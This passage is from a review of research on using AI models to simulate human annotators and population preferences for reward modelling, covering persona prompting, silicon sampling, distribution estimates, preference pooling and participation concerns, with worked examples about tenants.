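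### When naming a group helps

Earlier studies had reached mixed conclusions. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested 17 models on seven datasets of toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and political stance. Profiles changed more than 80% of the labels in the most extreme cases and raised accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. The effects varied widely with the model and the wording of the prompt, and no text's label changed in every model.

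Some of those gains may have little to do with demographics. Five of the seven datasets didn't come with usable profiles of their annotators, so Beck and colleagues borrowed profiles from people who had labeled a different dataset. They prompted the model with five profiles for each text and took a majority vote of its answers. Voting over several prompts can improve accuracy whatever the prompts contain. On the two datasets with profiles of their own annotators, InstructGPT's accuracy at predicting individual annotators' labels rose only from 43% to 44% for toxicity and from 34% to 37% for sentiment.

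In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), Hu and Collier suggested that the results were mixed because persona prompting has little effect where people's traits predict little about their answers. In many text-labeling tasks, traits such as age and gender explained less than 10% of the variance in people's labels. Traits predicted the answers to some survey questions well, and on those, large models trained on human preferences did best and could explain up to 81% of the variance.

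Persona prompting is most useful when the persona's trait predicts the judgment. If a user asks whether the city should cap rents, telling a judge to answer as a conservative could improve its labels considerably. If the user wants a note to a landlord about late rent, the same instruction would probably add little. According to *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Dong and colleagues (2024) argued that AI judges were unreliable because the available descriptions of people were often too sparse or simple to predict what those people would prefer on a particular task.

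But a judge that predicts individuals poorly can still be accurate about groups. In the late-rent example, it could predict exactly what share of older and younger tenants prefer the apologetic note and still be poor at guessing any one tenant's choice. Occhipinti and colleagues found losses in how well a judge matched groups, so the variety within each group can't fully explain them.

The choice of traits matters too. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) gave five small open-weight models every possible combination of the traits recorded in five datasets. They measured agreement with individual annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On toxicity, four of the five models did best with one to three traits. Mistral's agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation, and Qwen's rose from 0.157 to 0.294 with age,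 LGBTQ status and the importance of religion. These traits may have helped because toxic comments often attack people for them. Giving all eight traits never produced the best result, and it significantly reduced agreement for most models.

Profiles helped less on the other tasks. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered DeepSeek's agreement from 0.244 to 0.101. On offensiveness, race was the only trait that could help, raising Qwen's agreement from 0.205 to 0.256. This gain may be compatible with the finding that race profiles hurt, because Kamruzzaman and colleagues combined all annotators into one score. Most of POPQUORN's annotators were white, so a gain for them could outweigh a loss for Black annotators.

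Picking the best combination also makes the method look better than it is. Eight traits can form 255 combinations, and the best of them will often beat the plain prompt partly by luck. There are 92 combinations of one to three traits but only one with all eight, so the short profiles had many more chances to do well. A developer would have to choose the traits using one set of labels and test them on another.

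Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that naming a trait helps when the groups within it treat the same words as signs of toxicity. They argue that a prompt can't satisfy both men and women if the two groups react to words in opposite ways. But each prompt named the individual annotator's own gender, so a model with accurate information about how the groups differed could have used it. It seems more likely that the models lacked that information.

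### Training on demographics

If models lack that knowledge, developers could try to add it through training. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict 147,297 ratings that 2,614 people in the United States gave for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and chatbot safety. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, an ID number for that annotator, or both.

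The researchers first tested the models on new texts rated by the same people. Demographics improved the predictions somewhat, but ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID numbers made no real difference. When they tested the models on people who weren't in the training data, neither kind of information helped. ID numbers couldn't have helped, because the models had no data on a new person's number. But if the models had learned how, say, older women tend to rate emails, they should have been better at predicting the ratings of other older women.

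Orlikowski and colleagues tested what the model had learned instead by separating people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data from people who shared a common combination. Demographics helped mainly with people whose combination was unique. If a dataset has only one Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description works like an ID number, and the model can learn his habits from his other ratings. Demographics gave no consistent gain for common combinations, where the model would have had to learn something about the group.

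### Describing the person instead of the group

A person's earlier labels don't have this problem, because a judge can read them in the prompt even if the person is new. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of describing an annotator: demographics, past ratings, and a "value profile". To make a value profile, a language model reads some of a person's past ratings and briefly describes the values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model then predicts the person's other ratings from the description. The researchers trained this second model on half of the annotators and tested it on the other half.

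Past ratings generally improved the predictions most, followed by value profiles and then demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, where demographics predicted answers better than value profiles did because the demographics included political affiliation, which fits Hu and Collier's condition. On the four large datasets, the best value profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the past ratings. People can also read their value profiles and correct what a system has inferred about them.

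Sorensen and colleagues also sorted annotators by the value profile that best predicted their ratings. For the OpinionQA poll, this largely recovered the split between liberals and conservatives, though the method wasn't given anyone's politics. For the DICES safety ratings, two profiles captured 60% of the useful information, one describing people who tolerate offensive language and the other describing people who are sensitive to possible harm. With four profiles, each one included people from every demographic group in similar proportions. How strict someone is seems to matter a lot for safety ratings, and a few past ratings reveal it better than race or age does.

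Most of these datasets contain ratings or survey answers. The researchers included choices between chatbot responses from PRISM, but had too little data for a firm conclusion. He et al. studied such choices more closely. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgments on pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and could say they had no preference. Afterward, they watched a replay of their work and explained their reasoning aloud. He et al. then gave an AI judge one to eight of a person's past judgments, with or without the explanations, and asked it to predict that person's other choices.

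The best results on harmlessness came from giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of a person's past judgments with their explanations. It predicted 58.1% of choices correctly, compared with 48.2% without any information about the person. On helpfulness, the same setup raised accuracy from 50.0% to 55.8%. Averaged over all the setups, the gains were only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. Adding records of what people clicked and how long they looked at each response often made the predictions worse.

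Some of the improvement was specific to the person, because examples from a different annotator worked less well, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the method did not clearly beat simply guessing the person's most frequent answer. It matters most whom a judge represents when someone disagrees with the majority, and in those cases the judge predicted the person's answer about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess among the three options. He and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so we don't know how much better a perfect method could do.

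They also didn't test demographic profiles, so the study doesn't show how much worse persona prompting would do on the same choices. Persona prompting could affect preference labels differently from ratings. A profile that makes a judge equally stricter about every response doesn't change which response in a pair wins, so much of the harm seen in offensiveness ratings might disappear. A stereotype could still change the winner if it affected one response more than the other, for example if a judge told to answer as a woman objected to a mild joke in one of them.

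Collecting past judgments also takes far more work than adding a line to a prompt. To represent older tenants this way, a developer might simulate 100 of them and count the votes. If each simulation used eight past judgments from a real older tenant, the developer would need at least 800 labels, along with the tenants' explanations.

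## Asking a model to predict a population's answers

A developer who wants to know how older tenants would choose between two responses can ask a model what percentage of older tenants would prefer the apologetic note, rather than simulate tenants one at a time and count their votes. Researchers call this perspective-taking, which means estimating how a group would judge something instead of giving one's own judgment. Simulating individuals came first, mostly in research on opinion polls, and its problems are a large part of the reason for asking about the group directly.

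### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, in place of survey respondents. The people whose writing trained GPT-3 aren't a representative sample of voters. To correct for this, the researchers took the traits of real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and turned each participant's traits into a short first-person backstory. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They called the result a silicon sample. It works like weighting in a poll:

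$$P(\text{vote}) = \sum_b P(\text{vote} \mid b) \times P(b)$$

Here *b* is a backstory. *P*(*b*), how common that backstory is, comes from the real survey, and the probability of a vote given the backstory comes from the model. Suppose a model gives older tenants a 70% chance of choosing the note and younger tenants a 40% chance. In a town where 30% of tenants are older, the estimate is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.40, or 49%, even if young people wrote nearly all of the model's training text.

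GPT-3 estimated the Republican candidate's share of the vote at 39.1% in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020. The actual shares among the survey's participants were 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2%. The 2020 estimate may have been the furthest off because that election came after GPT-3's training data ended. GPT-3's answers matched individual participants' reported votes 85% to 89% of the time.

However, the backstories included each participant's party and ideology, which almost reveal the answer. The match was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for independents, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues argued that the model's answers would match a group's answers overall, in both average and spread, but didn't claim that it could predict individuals.

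### Answers that vary too little

The spread of simulated answers was a problem in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues gave ChatGPT the profiles of 7,530 ANES participants and had it answer as each one, rating groups such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They collected about 30 simulated answers per participant and compared the ratings of 11 groups with the real ones.

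Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the real average, but this is a loose test because a standard deviation here is roughly 20 points. The simulated answers also varied much less than the real ones, and simulated partisans were too extreme, with errors reaching 10 or 20 points. Simulated Democrats, for example, liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

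Bisbee and colleagues then used both datasets to measure how traits such as age and income relate to people's feelings. In 48% of cases, the simulated data gave a significantly different result from the real data, and in about a third of those the relationship was reversed. The same prompt also gave different answers in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

They also showed how the missing variation would affect a study's design. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in partisans' hostility to the other party since 2012. The researcher would need 129 people based on the real data but only 16 based on ChatGPT's answers, because the simulated change is larger and the simulated people disagree less. A study of 16 real people would detect the real change only about 15% of the time.

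### One persona, one answer

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, looked for the cause. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from OpinionQA, the test based on Pew polls, as each of 100 personas. For a smaller set of personas and questions, they repeated each request 50 times. For 57% of these requests, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time.

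Each persona had only six traits: race, sex, age, education, income and party. People who share all six still disagree, so a persona that gives the same answer all 50 times can't represent all of them, even though one real person might also answer that consistently.

The problem extends beyond opinions. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of tries. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A on all 200 tries. On some tasks of this kind, the model's preferred answer was more than a million times as likely as the next one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, can't fix this, because recovering a 70–30 split from those odds would take a temperature of about 17 and OpenAI's limit is 2.

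Instruction tuning seems to make the problem worse. The researchers asked each model for a particular split of answers and measured the gap as the share of answers that would have to change to match it. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average gap was about 0.2 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the instruction-tuned versions. The developers of OLMo 2 released a copy from every stage of training, and the gap grew at each stage after the base model.

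In preference labels, this would make a narrow majority look unanimous. Suppose 55% of older tenants prefer the note, but every simulated older tenant picks it. A reward model trained on the real split would score the note 0.20 higher than the alternative. Training on the simulated votes would keep widening the gap between the two scores, because no finite gap fits a unanimous vote perfectly.

### Adding the disagreement back

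One of the first AI labelers meant to copy a crowd, in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), dealt with this by adding noise. *AlpacaFarm* was designed to let researchers test RLHF methods without paying annotators. Its labels were preferences, not ratings.

The first attempt used GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%). But GPT-4's labels were too consistent, so training on them didn't reproduce over-optimization, a known problem with human labels in which a chatbot's reward scores keep rising while people stop seeing improvement in its answers.

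The researchers therefore built 13 simulated annotators from different models, prompts and examples, and reversed 25% of the labels at random. They then ranked 11 methods and models under simulated and human feedback. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models the researchers hadn't trained. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human labels.

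This copies how much a crowd disagrees but not what it disagrees about. If a share *p* of the simulated annotators prefers the note, the share after the random reversals is:

$$0.75p + 0.25(1 - p) = 0.25 + 0.5p$$

The noise turns a unanimous choice into 75% and a 55% majority into 52.5%. It moves every comparison halfway toward an even split, whether real people find the comparison easy or divisive. The noise is also unrelated to anyone's age, politics or values. Dubois and colleagues therefore showed that simulated labels can be useful for comparing training methods, but not that the labels represent any particular group.

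Jang and colleagues varied the answers less arbitrarily, by shuffling the order of the options, rewording the question and moving the persona within the prompt. This cut the gap between the simulated answers and Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans also went in the right direction on 76% of the questions, up from 64%, which suggests that shuffling did more than spread the answers out evenly.

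### Asking for the whole distribution

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly what share of Americans would choose each option, without any personas, the gap from Pew's results fell to 0.22. On the 25 questions where these estimates were worst, the gap was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated votes. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each Pew question didn't improve the simulation. According to Jang and colleagues, Meister and colleagues (2025) had already found that models describe opinion distributions better than they simulate them.

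A gap of 0.22 is still large, since more than a fifth of the answers would have to change to match the poll. Pew also publishes its results, so the model may have been recalling some of them. The estimates were for the American public as a whole, so they don't show how well a model can predict the answers of older tenants.

A compromise is to ask for many individual answers in a single prompt. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) calls this "fast" silicon sampling and the usual one-at-a-time method "slow". When a model writes 100 answers together, the earlier ones are in its context, so it can vary the later ones. In tests by Jang and colleagues, these lists came within 0.03 of the requested split, compared with 0.52 for separate answers. The prompt stated the correct split, though, so the tests show only that a model can follow a distribution it is given, without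 testing whether it can predict what people think.

Developers can also train a model on survey results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025) describes work in which training models to match the distribution of answers in international surveys brought simulated answers closer to real ones. Jang and colleagues expect a lasting fix to come from this general kind of training. They suggest rewarding a model for a whole set of answers, because rewarding each answer separately teaches it to repeat the best one. But training on surveys only works where someone has already asked people the questions.

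### Simulating people one by one

More information about each person might improve the simulated individuals. *AI-generated survey data*, a guide to research methods, recommends building simulated people from interviews where accuracy is critical, and calls demographic prompts a poor substitute. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that Gallup has begun researching simulated respondents. Another Verasight report, Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, compared 2,000 American adults with a matched simulated sample and concluded that the simulation failed on both political and non-political questions. Verasight sells survey research, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

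The closest test for AI labelers, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used real choices between chatbot responses. The researchers brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in the PRISM study two years earlier, and had each person compare four models without knowing which was which. They then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment, using the profile that person had given for PRISM. These profiles are unusually detailed and include demographics as well as people's own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave.

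The simulated participants ranked the four models roughly correctly overall. But they predicted individual choices far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow, and they were much more alike than the real participants. They also brought up different topics than the real participants did and were more influenced by the order of the responses.

The surveys showed the same pattern. A developer might get the right answer from simulated users when choosing between two chatbots. But if the developer used them to train a reward model meant to reflect people who disagree, the model would miss much of that disagreement. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

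### Estimating a group's average

If models are better at describing groups than at imitating their members, developers need to know how good the descriptions are. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat this as a problem in statistics. The aim is to estimate a single number, such as the share of women who would find a comment toxic. One can survey some women, ask other people to guess, or ask a model. Amin and colleagues compare these by their expected squared error:

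$$\text{error} = b^2 + cV + \frac{(1 - c)V}{k}$$

Here *b* is the bias, or how far off the estimates are on average. *V* is the variance, or how much a single estimate varies around that average. *k* is the number of estimates averaged together, and *c* is the correlation between their errors. Averaging more estimates shrinks only the last term, so it can't remove a bias or an error that all the estimates share.

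Suppose that 30% of a group finds a comment toxic. A randomly chosen member says yes (1) with a probability of 0.3 and no (0) with a probability of 0.7. The expected squared error of that one answer is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Random members have no bias and their errors are unrelated, so averaging *k* of them divides this by *k*. Now suppose a model's estimates are too high by 0.2 on average, with a variance of 0.01:

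| Source of the estimate | Calculation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One member of the group | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Four members | 0.21 / 4 | 0.0525 |
| The model, asked once | 0.2² + 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The model, asked ten times | 0.2² + 0.01 / 10 | 0.041 |
| A hundred members | 0.21 / 100 | 0.0021 |

The model beats four people even though it typically answers 50% when the truth is 30%, because one person's yes or no is a very crude measure of a percentage. But asking the model again barely helps, even if its errors are unrelated, as the table assumes. Its error can never fall below 0.04, and six people would have a smaller error than that.

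Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments, each of which about 55 women and 55 men had rated for toxicity, and added ratings from non-binary people. They then asked models and a separate set of people what percentage of each group would call each comment toxic. For women's judgments, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. For all three groups, a single model estimate was also more accurate than a single person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. Group members tended to underestimate how many others would object.

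People did especially badly at guessing the views of a group they didn't belong to, particularly when women guessed men's views. Amin and colleagues suggest that two errors add up. A man guessing how women would judge a comment may know few of the women who would object most, and may also apply his own higher threshold. If each error lowers his guess by 0.1, the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04, which is twice the 0.02 from squaring each error separately and adding the results. They argue that a model's errors are less likely to reinforce each other because those errors come from different stages of training, but they describe their evidence for this as soft.

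Consistency helps when a model predicts a population's answers, although it is a flaw when the model imitates a crowd. In one 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, instruction tuning cut the variance of the estimates from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the average bias from 0.009 to 0.098. With only a single estimate, the lower variance mattered more than the added bias. Results also depended heavily on the choice of model, and the weaker models did worse than people.

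### Why a biased estimate can still be the worse label

The comparison with three to five people holds for a single comment, but reward models learn from thousands of items, which changes the result. Suppose 30% of the group finds each of 1,000 similar comments toxic, and one person rates each comment. Each rating is a poor estimate, but their average will be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true rate. If the model's estimate is 20 points too high on every comment, its average will also be 20 points too high. A reward model trained on those estimates would learn the bias unless developers corrected it, for example with a small set of human labels.

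A model can also have a low error and still miss how groups differ. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men find a comment toxic. A model that answers 55% for both is off by only five points for each group, but its answers don't show the developer whose judgment it represents. Amin and colleagues tested for this by correlating the real difference between two groups on each comment with the estimated difference.

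For women and men, the best model's correlation was 0.34 and that of people guessing their own group's views was 0.27, but the difference wasn't significant. For men and non-binary people, the human guesses had a correlation of 0.31, while several large models scored between 0.05 and 0.08, which was significantly worse. Even the higher correlations are low, and the models are much better at estimating how toxic a comment seems in general than which group will mind it more.

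### Small and specific groups

Models' estimates usually got worse for narrower groups. Using the DICES safety ratings, Amin and colleagues asked 16 models how college-educated people would judge a chatbot conversation, then college-educated women, then college-educated Black or Latina women. The error rose at each step for every model. It was also generally higher for less common racial groups, such as Black raters, than for white raters. The researchers argue that models have seen less text about such groups, and that more of it consists of stereotypes.

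Some of the rise may come from the human ratings instead. DICES has about ten raters for each combination of race and gender, and fewer with a college degree. If five people represent a group in which 30% would call a conversation unsafe, their average has an expected squared error of 0.21 / 5, or 0.042. Even a perfect estimate of the group's view would show that much error on average. This affects the racial comparison less, because DICES recruited similar numbers from each racial group.

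For several models, the error fell as the group narrowed from Gen Z people to Gen Z men to Gen Z men without education beyond high school, so noise can't explain everything. Amin and colleagues suggest that the training data may represent these young men well. A group's size is therefore only a rough guide to how well a model can estimate the group's views, and a developer has to check each group.

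People in small groups are also hard to recruit for labeling. The researchers found enough non-binary participants for only about 15 ratings per comment. The groups whose views a model estimates worst are often those for which a developer has the fewest human labels to check its estimates against.

### When reasoning made estimates worse

Writing out their reasoning before answering usually helps models with difficult questions, but it often made these predictions worse. Amin and colleagues read the reasoning and found that models tended to drift from predicting how many people would call a comment toxic to judging whether it was toxic under the prompt's definitions. The researchers call this criterion drift.

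One comment included the words "MEN ARE TRASH". A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reasoned that non-binary people weren't the target, and estimated that 42% of them would find the comment toxic. In fact, 89% did. They had apparently reacted to its hostility, regardless of the target.

Reasoning tended to lower the models' estimates, which helped those that had started too high. The true average was 63%. Without reasoning, a smaller Qwen model had averaged 79% and a larger one 61%, so lowering the estimates brought the smaller model closer to the true average and took the larger one further away. Adding definitions and examples to the prompt also had mixed effects. Giving GPT-5.1 three sample comments with their real percentages made it less accurate.

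AI labelers are probably prone to the same drift when they compare responses. If a developer asks which response older tenants would prefer, a model that reasons at length may instead work out which response gives better advice. It might then choose the letter about tenants' rights because it is more informative, even if most older tenants would choose the note.

### Flattened groups

Some critics object to simulating groups at all. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups in the United States. The participants answered open questions as themselves, and some answered as they imagined members of another group would.

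On questions about identity and politics, models' answers on behalf of certain groups sounded more like outsiders' imitations than like members' own answers. This was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues link this to a long history of other people speaking for disabled people. They attribute the pattern to online text rarely identifying its author's group, which means that much of the text that mentions a group comes from people outside it.

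The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted each set of 100 answers into five categories, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Raising the temperature made GPT-4's answers incoherent before they became as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to training that rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, and conclude that newer models trained the same way will have the same problem. But that kind of training, like the training of a reward model, penalizes a model least when its probabilities match how often each answer occurs, so in principle it should preserve disagreement. The results from Jang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning flattens answers more, and all four models that Wang and colleagues tested had undergone some form of instruction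 tuning.

Asking a model what percentage of a group would choose each response preserves some of the disagreement that a single answer would hide. When there are only two responses, one percentage describes the group's whole split. It doesn't show which members disagree or why. Asking about narrower subgroups could help explain this, but the model's estimates are least reliable for those subgroups.

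The objection is also weaker for labeling than for interviews. On labeling tasks such as judging toxicity, Wang and colleagues found no sign that models' answers resembled those of outsiders, because naming a group changed the answers very little. They accept that replacing people on such tasks may sometimes be permissible, for example when labeling by hand would cost too much.

### Consent and participation

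Even a perfectly accurate simulation would leave people out of the process. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed or tested replacing human participants with AI, including Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* paper and the work by Argyle and colleagues. The reasons given included speed (14 of the 16), cost (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protecting people from harm (six).

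Agnew and colleagues separate practical problems, such as invented facts and outdated attitudes, from problems that better models can't solve. They argue that participation should give people some power over what a developer builds. A participant can withhold data, drop out, complain or report unethical conduct to a journalist. Older tenants might refuse to help train a chatbot for a company that handles evictions, but a model simulating them will label whatever the company supplies. Agnew and colleagues find it especially troubling when developers simulate marginalized groups to make their data more diverse, since those groups have often had no say in technology that affects them.

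Amin and colleagues don't dispute this. They write that the most accurate estimate and the most legitimate decision can come from different sources, and that high-stakes decisions may require the people affected to take part. They claim only that a model can sometimes estimate a group's average better than a few people can.

One reply is that annotators never had much power. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers, and Agnew and colleagues themselves criticize projects that call people participants without giving them any influence. Replacing a contractor with a model therefore takes away less power than replacing a tenants' association would. Contractors do have some power, though, because they can quit or speak to the press.

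A better argument for simulation is that it can protect people from labeling work that involves reading threats and abuse for hours. Agnew and colleagues grant that a model's technical failings don't undermine this argument. They accept that some communities may want to give up their role in development, but say developers should ask first. A tenants' association could, for example, let a model label routine comparisons and have its members label the disputed ones.

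## Choosing the population through training data and written principles

A developer who wants labels that reflect older tenants' preferences can describe those tenants in a prompt, but can also train a model on labels from older tenants, or ask them for written principles and have an AI labeler apply those. Researchers have tried both of these other methods with real people. Both change how a model behaves, but neither guarantees that the model represents the people it learned from.

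### What pooling does to a disagreement

Developers usually train a reward model on everyone's labels at once, without information about who gave which label. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that influenced a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. They proved that standard training with the Bradley-Terry formula then ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of labelers who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

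With two responses, this favors the majority's choice, but with three it may not. Suppose 100 tenants compare the apologetic note, the letter about tenants' rights, and a message threatening to sue the landlord. Sixty like the note best, then the letter, then the threat. The other 40 like the letter best, then the threat, then the note.

| Response | Comparisons won | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Note | 60% against the letter, 60% against the threat | 0.60 |
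| Letter | 40% against the note, 100% against the threat | 0.70 |
| Threat | 40% against the note, 0% against the letter | 0.20 |

Most tenants like the note best, but the letter has the highest Borda count because nobody likes it least. A reward model fitted to these labels would score the letter about 0.3 higher than the note and so predict that 58% of tenants prefer the letter to the note, when only 40% do. The note would win only if more than two thirds of the labelers liked it best. If the developer had not offered the threat, the note would have won 60 to 40, so the choice of candidate responses can change the winner as well as limit what people can express.

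The proof assumes unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. A response that everyone finds acceptable may be better than one that 40% of people like least, so the outcome isn't necessarily bad. But developers who pool labels are using this voting rule, even if they didn't intend to.

The rule also rewards people who misreport their preferences. If the 60 tenants claimed to prefer the threat to the letter, the letter's count would fall to 0.40 and the note would win. A paid contractor has little reason to do this, but a campaign group might if a developer invited it to label responses.

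Pooling can hurt a minority too. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly but hurts poorer students badly. A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. The researchers proved that no method can always work out how responses rank by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that favoring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

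One proposal is to train the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each response, which should be wide where labelers disagree. This was tested on Anthropic's data, where some labels were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. When the model was trained on only one kind of label, differences between responses accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in estimated scores, depending on the kind. When it was trained on both, the figure fell to 53%. The method therefore detected a conflict that was not marked in the training data. But the conflict was between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people, and a wide range of scores doesn't show who disagrees with whom.

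### Training on one group's labels

If a developer does know who gave each label, it can train a separate model for each group. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Women rated the responses as more toxic than men did. Ratings of emotional awareness were higher among conservatives than liberals, and higher among Black participants than white participants.

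For each comparison between two groups, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from both and trained separate chatbots on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and repeated the training with seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini then scored the chatbots' responses. Chatbots trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, chatbots trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and chatbots trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

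These differences are real but modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the chatbots trained on women's and men's ratings. All seven models learned from the same raters, so repeating the training can't show whether another sample of women and men would produce the same gap. It would help to know how much two chatbots differ when researchers divide the raters at random.

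Ali and colleagues describe the higher emotional awareness scores as improvements, but GPT-4o mini gave those scores. The researchers found that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, which doesn't show that Black or conservative participants would agree with it. Nobody asked Black participants which of the two chatbots they found more emotionally aware. The experiment shows that choosing a different group changes the chatbot, but not that the resulting chatbot suits the group.

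How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data explains some of the pattern, since the last method discarded every response that raters disagreed about, which was roughly 85% of the total. But averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves just one rating per response. Unlike a majority vote, an average still reflects a dissenter's rating.

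Other methods aim to adapt a model to a group using fewer labels. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including personalized reward models and Group Preference Optimization. A developer could also train one model per community and weight their outputs by each community's share of the population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test. If the model for older tenants represents them poorly, giving it the correct weight won't fix the error.

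### Training on one person's labels

The smallest population a developer can choose is a single person. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the preferences that people had given for PRISM. The first learned from everyone's pooled preferences. The second also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which it receives along with that person's messages. The researchers compared these with ordinary Llama and with Llama given a description of the participant in its prompt, by having the 530 returning participants talk to all four.

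| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating after conversation, compared with ordinary Llama (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled preferences plus a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training a model on people's labels worked better than giving it descriptions of those people. The descriptions made its responses less popular than giving it no information about them, seemingly in large part because they led to shorter responses. Participants preferred longer responses, and an extra 100 characters in the first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.6. The trained models wrote more, which explains some of their advantage. After adjusting for length, the personalized model still had a clear lead over ordinary Llama, while the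 pooled model lost more of its lead.

About three quarters of the personalized model's gain in ratings came from the pooled preferences. This is weak evidence that it hardly matters whose labels a developer uses. PRISM had only about 46 ratings per person, which isn't much to learn someone's taste from. The pooled model could also adapt to different people indirectly, because people with different preferences tend to ask about different things. And the average gain from personalization could be small even if people with unusual preferences gained a lot.

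Simulated participants would have been a poor guide to this question. When GPT-4o played each participant and ranked the conversations that the real person had held, it put the pooled model ahead of the personalized one, while people preferred the personalized one. It picked the participant's favorite model 40% of the time, or 32% when it also held the conversations itself, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

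### Principles written by the public

Unlike labels, written principles state openly what people want, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this makes a model's values easier for the public to understand and debate. Anthropic's researchers chose the principles for the first version of Constitutional AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public for principles instead.

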